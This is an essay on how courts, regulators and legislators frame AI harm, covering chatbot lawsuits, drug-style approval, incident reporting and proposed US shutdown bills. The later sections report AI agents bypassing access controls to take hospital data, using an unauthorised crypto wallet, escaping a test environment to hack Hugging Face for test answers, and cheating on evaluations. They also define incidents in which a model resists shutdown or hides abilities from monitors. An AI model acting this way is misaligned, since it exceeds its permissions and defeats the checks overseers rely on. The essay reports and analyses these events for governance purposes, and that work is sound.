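| Responsible party | The developer, perhaps its suppliers | The company that gave the assurances |
| Protected party | The injured person and the family | Consumers, especially children and parents |
| Measure | Injuries a plaintiff can prove | Misleading statements, people misled |
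| Institution | Private lawyers, judges and juries | State attorneys general and judges |
| Tool | Compensation, settlements | Civil penalties, court orders |

The states have asked for orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). These remedies go well beyond correcting false advertising, which OpenAI could do by no longer calling ChatGPT safe. The attorneys general seem to have started with the statute they had, which had recently helped states win a settlement from Meta over children's safety, and used it to address broader worries.

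### What the companies changed

Both companies have made changes of the kind the plaintiffs wanted.

| Change | Date | Pressure before it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI loses its rating as suitable for 12-year-olds | Around August 2024 | Garcia had not yet sued |
| Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to mental-health resources | After the first suits | Garcia's suit |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced October 2025 | Garcia's ruling, further suits, official inquiries |
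| OpenAI publishes plans for better crisis responses | 26 August 2025 | The Raines' suit, filed the same day |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | The Raines' suit |
| OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to find minors | January 2026 | More families' suits |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida's suit |

The first change preceded Garcia's suit by about two months, so the suit can't have caused it. The only evidence that a lawsuit caused any of the other changes is their timing. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) says Character.AI made its changes "in the wake of" the suits, which gives the order of events but doesn't establish cause.

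Timing is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused these changes. Before Character.AI announced its limit on minors, senators had questioned it about safety, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons, though it was unlikely to credit the people suing it. OpenAI published its post on 26 August, the day it was sued, but it had presumably started planning some of the safeguards earlier, so the suit may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the safeguards themselves.

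The kind of changes companies made fits the product frame better than the timing does. Conway's ruling favored complaints about features and gave plaintiffs little reason to complain about ideas. Age checks and parental controls are features that a company can add without deciding what a chatbot should say about despair, though improving crisis responses does require that decision.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

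The clearest sign that litigation affected a company is Character.AI's bankruptcy filing of 12 October 2026. The company's lawyers said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had helped prevent it from generating enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were one cause among several. The company also described AI entertainment as expensive to develop, and it was competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

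Investors once valued Character.AI at $1 billion, but when it filed for bankruptcy it had assets of between $50 million and $100 million. On 2 December it announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won its app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). About $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid is cash, and the court still has to hold a hearing on the sale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

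Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid claims competing with its other creditors, as happened to people harmed by Purdue's opioids. Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case may matter more to families with a claim against Character.AI than anything she wrote about speech, because Google could pay damages even if Character.AI went bankrupt.

The sale has also created a privacy problem that the product frame doesn't cover. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block it on privacy grounds (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). By their count, the assets included the chat histories of 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI now says that accounts and data belonging to under-18s will not go to the buyer. The app will keep running under its new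 owner, so the lawsuits have not taken the allegedly defective product off the market.

### Liability laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, states that software, including AI systems, is a product. This settles part of the question that Conway had to work out from cases about cars and video games. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

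Liability under the directive is strict, and three of its rules would help someone in the Raines' position:

- Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as death and physical injury.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company then has to rebut it.

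The directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot's words count as a product, because under its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice will probably cite that case. The victim will reply that the software generated the advice, so the fault lies in the software. European judges may draw much the same line as Conway did.

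A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to sue AI developers or users who were at fault. If a claimant proved the fault, the court could have presumed that it led to the AI's output. That might have helped someone rejected by a biased hiring system, who has no injury that product law recognises. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. Such claims now depend mostly on each country's own rules about fault.

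The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under U.S. federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, two weeks after Garcia and Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing. Victims, states and the federal attorney general could all sue developers over unsafe design, missing warnings or broken promises about safety. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Passing it would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a company could still argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words.

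### Product liability and catastrophic risk

Product liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them. This deterrent works less well as the possible harm gets bigger.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A purely self-interested company would therefore not spend $200 million on a precaution that eliminated the danger. The worst catastrophes might also leave no court to hear the claim.

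Some harms also have no obvious plaintiff. If AI systems gradually took over decisions from people, or made an election a little less honest, everyone would be affected but hardly anyone could prove a personal injury. Proof is difficult even in cases about a single death, and it can come only after the person has died.

Product law can also miss dangers that arise before a model is on sale, as Maas pointed out. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because experimental models had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on product liability. Nuisance law better suits a danger whose victims have not yet been identified, but judges in Oklahoma refused to apply it to opioids.

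Supporters of liability have tried to extend it to catastrophes in several ways. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could have been a disaster, the court would make the developer pay for both the harm and the risk of disaster. For example, if an incident did $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the developer would owe the $1 million plus $100 million, the expected value of the larger harm.

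This would make developers care about catastrophes while they can still pay damages. But someone has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and no reliable method exists. The award in the example is also 100 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses, and the scheme can't work if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

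Compulsory insurance covers damages that a company couldn't pay itself. American nuclear plants must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. An insurer with its own money at stake might inspect AI developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, so any policy would have a limit. The nuclear scheme caps liability for the same reason. The developer would again have no financial incentive to prevent losses beyond that limit.

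A safe harbour protects companies from some lawsuits if they meet a standard in advance. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed that government-licensed private bodies certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive this protection. A California bill in 2025 took a similar approach. Unlike a lawsuit, an audit happens before anyone is hurt. A small developer may also prefer a known standard to an unpredictable jury.

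But companies would choose and pay their auditors, who would be tempted to compete by being lenient, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors also check for the dangers they know about, so if a model did harm in a way nobody had thought to test, the certificate could protect its developer when the victims had no other safeguard. A legislature could reduce that risk by withdrawing the protection from firms that hid evidence or ignored a warning, though the victims would again have to prove in court that a firm had done so.

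## AI harm as a public-health problem: approval, reporting and adaptation

Drug regulators, like AI auditors, can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. They make companies test a drug before selling it, but they also collect reports of side effects for as long as people take it. Other health officials try to limit the damage an illness does once it has spread.

People who see AI as a health problem have borrowed all three practices, and the resulting tools differ a good deal.

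| Question | Premarket approval | Reporting after release | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Models that nobody has shown to be safe | Faults that appear only in wide use | A society unprepared for what models can do |
| Responsible party | The developer, who must prove safety | The developer, who must report what goes wrong | Governments, and any organisation that AI could harm |
| Protected party | Future users and bystanders | Later users, who benefit from earlier reports | Everyone, including people who never use AI |
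| Measure | Test results | Incidents, share of users affected | Damage done by a given capability |
| Institution | A licensing agency | A regulator or public database | Many, from banks to election offices |
| Tool | Permission to release | Incident reports, monitoring | Staff training, backups, compensation |

### From a poisoned medicine to premarket approval

Until 1938, American drug law dealt mainly with deception. In 1916, for example, federal chemists found that Clark Stanley's snake oil was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine. But a company could legally sell a poison as medicine if it labelled the bottle correctly.

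In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had been giving safely as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity, then sent out 633 shipments of it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

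The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and with local officials they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. They had the power to seize the drug only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It didn't, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

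A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The FDA credits the public outcry with getting the bill passed and changing what it required of drug makers. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, and companies then had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, the FDA had mostly confiscated adulterated drugs until then, but afterwards it increasingly evaluated new ones. Kingdon's point about remedies that exist before there is a chance to adopt them explains only part of this, because the disaster also changed what the bill required.

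The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to block a drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which draws on this history in its plan for licensing AI models. In 1960 FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey rejected an application to sell the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Thalidomide was already on sale in dozens of countries, where it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In 1962 Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

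A company now tests a new drug in stages:

1. It studies the compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing it on people, the company must give the FDA the animal data, the study design and the lead investigator's qualifications, and an ethics board must approve the study, as AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* explains.
2. In phase 1, typically 20 to 100 people take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
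3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works and for common side effects.
4. In phase 3, researchers usually assign several hundred to 3,000 patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and measure an outcome they chose in advance, called an endpoint.
5. The FDA weighs the benefits against the risks and may approve the drug for a particular condition at particular doses.

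Each stage exposes more people than the one before, and the company may go on only if the earlier results justify it.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process in which new AI models would come out only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Anthropic had introduced Mythos weeks earlier, and Hassett was worried about hacking. He proposed a health regulator's tool for a model that other officials were treating as a security threat, so people who frame AI risk differently can propose the same tool.

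The White House soon backed away. Trump's voluntary June order gave the government 30 days to review a model before release, down from 90 in an early draft, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). By July the template under discussion was FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But the drug comparison still has prominent supporters. In October Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

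Supporters most want to copy the burden of proof in premarket approval. The company must prove that its product is safe, and it earns nothing from the product until it does. Under ordinary enforcement, an agency with a small budget has to find out that a product is harmful and then prove it, often long after the damage. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that AI developers should also have to prove their products safe, and that a regulator should be able to audit them as the FDA audits drug factories.

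*Certified Safe* describes how approval could work for AI, though it takes most of its procedure from the approval of new aircraft designs. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. It would have to submit a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow, and its security measures. The regulator would monitor the training, during which it and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could release the model and what the developer must do afterwards.

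### How well the drug comparison fits

A drug has a fixed formula, so patients get the same compound that researchers tested, but a model's behaviour changes with further training, with what users type and with the tools and websites it can reach. Developers also replace models quickly. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, long-standing critics of AI licensing point out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many models are released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. A regulator could not keep up with reviewing every update, so it would have to decide which ones were big enough to review.

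Drugs also have far fewer uses than general chatbots. The FDA approves a pill for a particular condition, such as high blood pressure, after trials on people who have it. A general chatbot might write a contract, diagnose a rash and comfort a teenager. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that drug-style review works best for particular applications, because nobody can list in advance all the harms that a base model might cause. A regulator could, for example, review a chatbot sold as a therapist much as it reviews a medical device, but that would leave out general chatbots that people use for the same purpose.

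Trials of AI also have no agreed dose or endpoint. A drug trial might compare patients' blood pressure after 12 weeks on 50 milligrams a day. For a chatbot, the dose could be minutes, messages or how much the user confides, and the outcome could be loneliness, exam results or something nobody has thought to measure. The AI Now Institute adds that regulators can't weigh risks against benefits until they agree on what it means for an AI system to work. Drugs also mostly harm the people who take them, but an AI model can harm a hospital that has never used it, and a trial of consenting users would miss that harm.

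The Just Security article argues that hacking is an exception, because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. That gives a regulator a fairly clear test, and hacking is the main ability the June order covers. But the test measures what a model can do, not how much damage will follow. The British institute has also seen models cheat on cyber evaluations, which suggests that even ability needs to be measured carefully.

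Critics also object that delaying drugs kills people. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Regulators get blamed for approving a bad drug but rarely for delaying a good one, so they tend to be too cautious. Javorsky accepts much of this argument, and blames regulators' caution for part of the drop in new drugs per billion dollars of research, which fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Small firms often can't afford the approval process and end up dependent on large ones.

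The thalidomide case supports delaying approval, since Frances Kelsey's delay at the FDA prevented thousands of injuries. How long a regulator should hold back an AI model depends on which mistake would be easier to undo, releasing it too early or too late. Users who wait an extra month for a slightly better programming assistant lose some productivity, but they can catch up.

According to the AI Now Institute, people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA made companies study them. A duty to test AI models and keep records could produce similar knowledge about AI, even if the regulator seldom refused a release.

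### Finding what the tests miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. In a trial of 3,000 people taking it, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will develop liver failure.

Drug regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. American doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the FDA, and a manufacturer that hears of a serious and unexpected one must report it within 15 days. Analysts look for side effects that make up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. If liver failure makes up 2 per cent of the reports about one drug and 0.5 per cent of the reports about all the others, the ratio is 4, which is a reason to investigate. The ratio doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, because reports are incomplete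 and don't show how many people took the drug without side effects. Researchers then have to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went through this process quickly. The FDA approved it in August 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction, and health officials recommended suspending its use. Comparisons with unvaccinated infants later suggested roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The maker withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

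AI incident databases resemble the first step, collecting reports, but most of the reports come from journalists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that uses AI to sort news stories into "incidents", where harm has happened, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. The monitor classes OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident, and OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) as a hazard, because the models had not yet been released. Counts from a monitor like this rise when journalists take more interest in AI, even if AI has not become more dangerous. They also miss harm that never makes the news.

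Developers know more about AI incidents than journalists do, and some laws now require them to share what they know. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. In the European Union, a code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to regulators rather than to the public.

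These duties did not cover an event in 2026. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents were responsible and that it had not disclosed this publicly. The company said it had treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour its developers did not want, mostly as a research question, and so had written about it in research publications. A company that saw the same behaviour as a side effect would have had a reason to report it.

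The agents had not caused a security breach or measurable harm, so the European code didn't clearly apply. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't cover the events either. Under California's law, for example, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, though the law separately covers some cases where a model deceives its developer.

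### OpenAI's 19 incidents

OpenAI started publishing its own incident reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch under the company's new framework. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In one incident that OpenAI marked "critical", an agent tried to get hospital data from a government website. When the site blocked it, the agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds, though it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another AI model was grading the work and marked some of the responses correct, and training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. On 26 June, a different agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given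 it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September.

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI learned of many only months later. The European deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that took three months to notice one could still report it on time. Such deadlines work only if developers also have to look for incidents. OpenAI has been developing ways to do this, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to detect when a model has done something wrong from users' reactions in real conversations.

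OpenAI also did not publish the number of agent runs behind the figure of nineteen, so readers cannot calculate a rate. A company that searches harder will find more incidents and look worse, which gives a developer a reason not to search, or not to publish, unless its competitors must do the same. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and lists the choices in designing one, including whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and whether to count events that could have caused harm but did not.

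The reports led to changes. OpenAI said it had cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. A drug company that learns of a side effect might similarly change the dose or the label's warning.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI has also published something closer to a health survey. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the sums are:

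- **Psychosis or mania:** 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week
- **Suicidal planning or intent:** 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

Some people may belong to both groups, so the two figures can't simply be added together.

These numbers are very large, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan during the year, though this annual figure for one country can't be compared directly with a weekly figure for the world. Distress may also lead people to turn to a chatbot.

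The estimates are uncertain too. If a detection system wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 users without symptoms, it would flag about 800,000 people, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can greatly change the figures.

To find out whether ChatGPT makes people's distress worse, researchers would need a comparison like the one between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. They could follow similar people who do and don't use it, or check whether signs of distress rise after an update makes the chatbot more flattering. Until someone does this, we can't conclude from the estimates that ChatGPT is harmless either. If it worsened distress for only 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million, it would harm 12,000 people in a week.

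The count is still useful. More than a million people a week may be discussing suicide with an AI, which is a strong reason to make its answers as good as possible, whatever caused their despair.

### Adapting to what AI can already do

Approval and reporting apply mainly to the model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should also reduce the harm done by capabilities that have already spread. They expect controls on models to weaken as training gets cheaper and more developers can release models without safeguards. Controls also block good uses, such as a student's questions about viruses.

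Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Controls on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. Haddon had similarly looked for ways to act before, during and after a car crash, and harm reduction for drug users also assumes that the activity will continue.

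Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a fake message written specially for that person. An AI model can write thousands of them. Imagine that the target is an arms manufacturer:

- **Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt.** The company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and governments can punish offenders.
- **Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed.** The company can train staff to recognise fake messages, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
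- **Remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.** The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that a foreign state that buys the stolen files can't be sure which designs are real.

If criminals make 1,000 attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success causes a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $10 million. Because the effects multiply, halving all three numbers cuts it to $1.25 million without any change to the AI model. But a new model that let criminals make eight times as many attempts would bring the loss back to $10 million. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a continuing cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. They also want developers to release models gradually, to give everyone else time to prepare.

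The June order that rejected an FDA for AI also contains substantial measures for adaptation. It directs the treasury secretary to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive AI tools (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

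Public-health reasoning can also lead away from strict regulation. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, in *AI Governance*, apply harm reduction to AI law and conclude that governments should probably start with voluntary standards, because statutes go out of date too quickly. They would add legal incentives for companies to follow the standards. Javorsky also reasons from health policy but wants a powerful licensing agency.

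### Responsibility and irreversible harm

A weekly percentage of distressed users doesn't show which company decision hurt which person. It can also make harm caused by a badly designed product look like illness the users already had. Adaptation can shift the cost of a danger from the company that created it to those exposed to it, such as the arms manufacturer that pays for the training and the false documents. Averages can also hide unequal harm. If a hiring system works slightly better for most applicants and much worse for one minority, its average result may improve.

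Population figures can also help assign responsibility. The lawyers who sued opioid distributors relied on pill counts, and reports that named each model and version would similarly let investigators compare developers' records. Wagner and colleagues point out that public-health researchers have long studied how discrimination and inequality damage health, so they know to look beyond the average. Adaptation can include penalties and compensation, and a legislature could make developers pay for it. This all requires someone to publish the figures by company and by group, but OpenAI's estimates cover only its own users as a whole.

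A public-health approach is harder to apply to irreversible harm, because it relies on learning about a side effect from the first people to suffer it and then protecting everyone else. Inspectors were able to collect nearly all of the poisoned elixir, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could become permanent before society has time to adapt. One of their examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They suggest removing harmful systems from power, which assumes that people would still be able to do so.

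Supporters of reporting can answer that disasters often follow smaller failures. An agent that gets past a website's access controls to download hospital statistics does little damage, but the incident warns of what a more capable agent might do. Adaptation can also happen before any harm occurs, as when a hospital installs backup power before anyone attacks the grid. These are good reasons to report near misses and prepare early, but such measures help only with dangers that give some warning or that somebody has foreseen.

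Premarket approval is better suited to irreversible harm because the regulator acts before the first failure. But Elixir Sulfanilamide was an easy case, since a few simple animal tests would have shown that it was deadly. Nobody has a comparably clear test for whether a model might one day escape human control.

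## One breach and two bills: the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government order a developer to stop a model. One would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, the other to the Department of Commerce.

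### The breach

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the testers had made the models less likely to refuse requests, so as to measure the most they could do, and had tried to keep them off the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, to get the answers to the test. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face's staff had detected the intruder and started to contain it.

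OpenAI had already released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

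This breach can be framed as several different problems. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as a combination of two risks, a dangerous ability and a loss of control. A security agency would worry about the hacking. But the models were also cheating on a test in a way nobody had intended, which would be a problem even in models that were bad at hacking. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI had found models cheating together weeks earlier, fixed the immediate faults and resumed training. A lawyer could call that negligence, and California later sued over the attack.

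### What the bills contain

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and prepares for an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which mostly concerns developers' day-to-day behavior.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
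|---|---|---|
| Cause | A model in use that slips out of human control | A developer that manages catastrophic risks badly |
| Responsible party | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger ones |
| Protected party | The public and critical infrastructure | The public |
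| Measure | Incidents | Audit findings, incidents |
| Institution | Homeland security secretary, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Commerce secretary and a new under secretary |
| Tool | A working off switch, shutdown orders | Published safety plans, outside audits, stop orders |
| Trigger for an order | An incident that has happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
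| Secrecy | Companies' non-public information stays secret | Incident reports stay secret, but redacted audits are public |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly for large developers, plus reviews at least every six months for the largest |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court | A hearing first, then a federal court |
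| State law | Overrides only freedom-of-information laws | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had happened. There are four kinds:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
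- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary could then order a proportionate response, up to switching the model off. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records for investigators and, where practicable, warn its users. If the company asked the secretary to reconsider and got no answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The request would not pause the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

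The FRONTIER Act has a slower procedure:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show adequate evidence for the order.
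4. A final order requires a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Before that, the courts can hear only constitutional objections.

This is close to the emergency procedure that Martijn Rasser proposed after the June export order.

Whether a bill treats AI risk as an emergency or a routine matter makes the most difference when nothing has gone wrong. At such times, the Kill Switch Act would require little beyond a working switch. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model. Large developers would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor each year to check that they were following it. The very largest would have to retain an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the government,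 to judge whether the plan itself was good enough. The test would be whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because licensed verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, while a technical standard in a statute is fixed. But the developer still hires the verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe at a company they assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. Dean Ball's safe harbour would have protected the developer instead. Few firms might take the job without that immunity, but with it, their main reason to do the job well is the risk of losing their licence.

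Both bills would allow the government to stop a model, but the FRONTIER Act, which is built around audits, has the wider stopping power. A FRONTIER order can reach a model that is still in development or used only by the company's own staff, and it can cover later models trained on that model's outputs. The Kill Switch Act is aimed at systems that companies offer to customers. However, it is the only one of the two that requires developers to be able to switch their models off, and an order to stop a model does little if the developer can't carry it out.

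The fines might not deter the biggest developers. A company with $20 billion a year in revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from one model, the company might lose less by defying a homeland security order and paying $20 million a day than by switching the model off. The FRONTIER Act's fine is half as large, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

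### Whether the Kill Switch Act would cover the breach

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office said the bill addressed problems caused by the Hugging Face breach and by the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law.

That is doubtful under the bill's definitions, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing a structured test.

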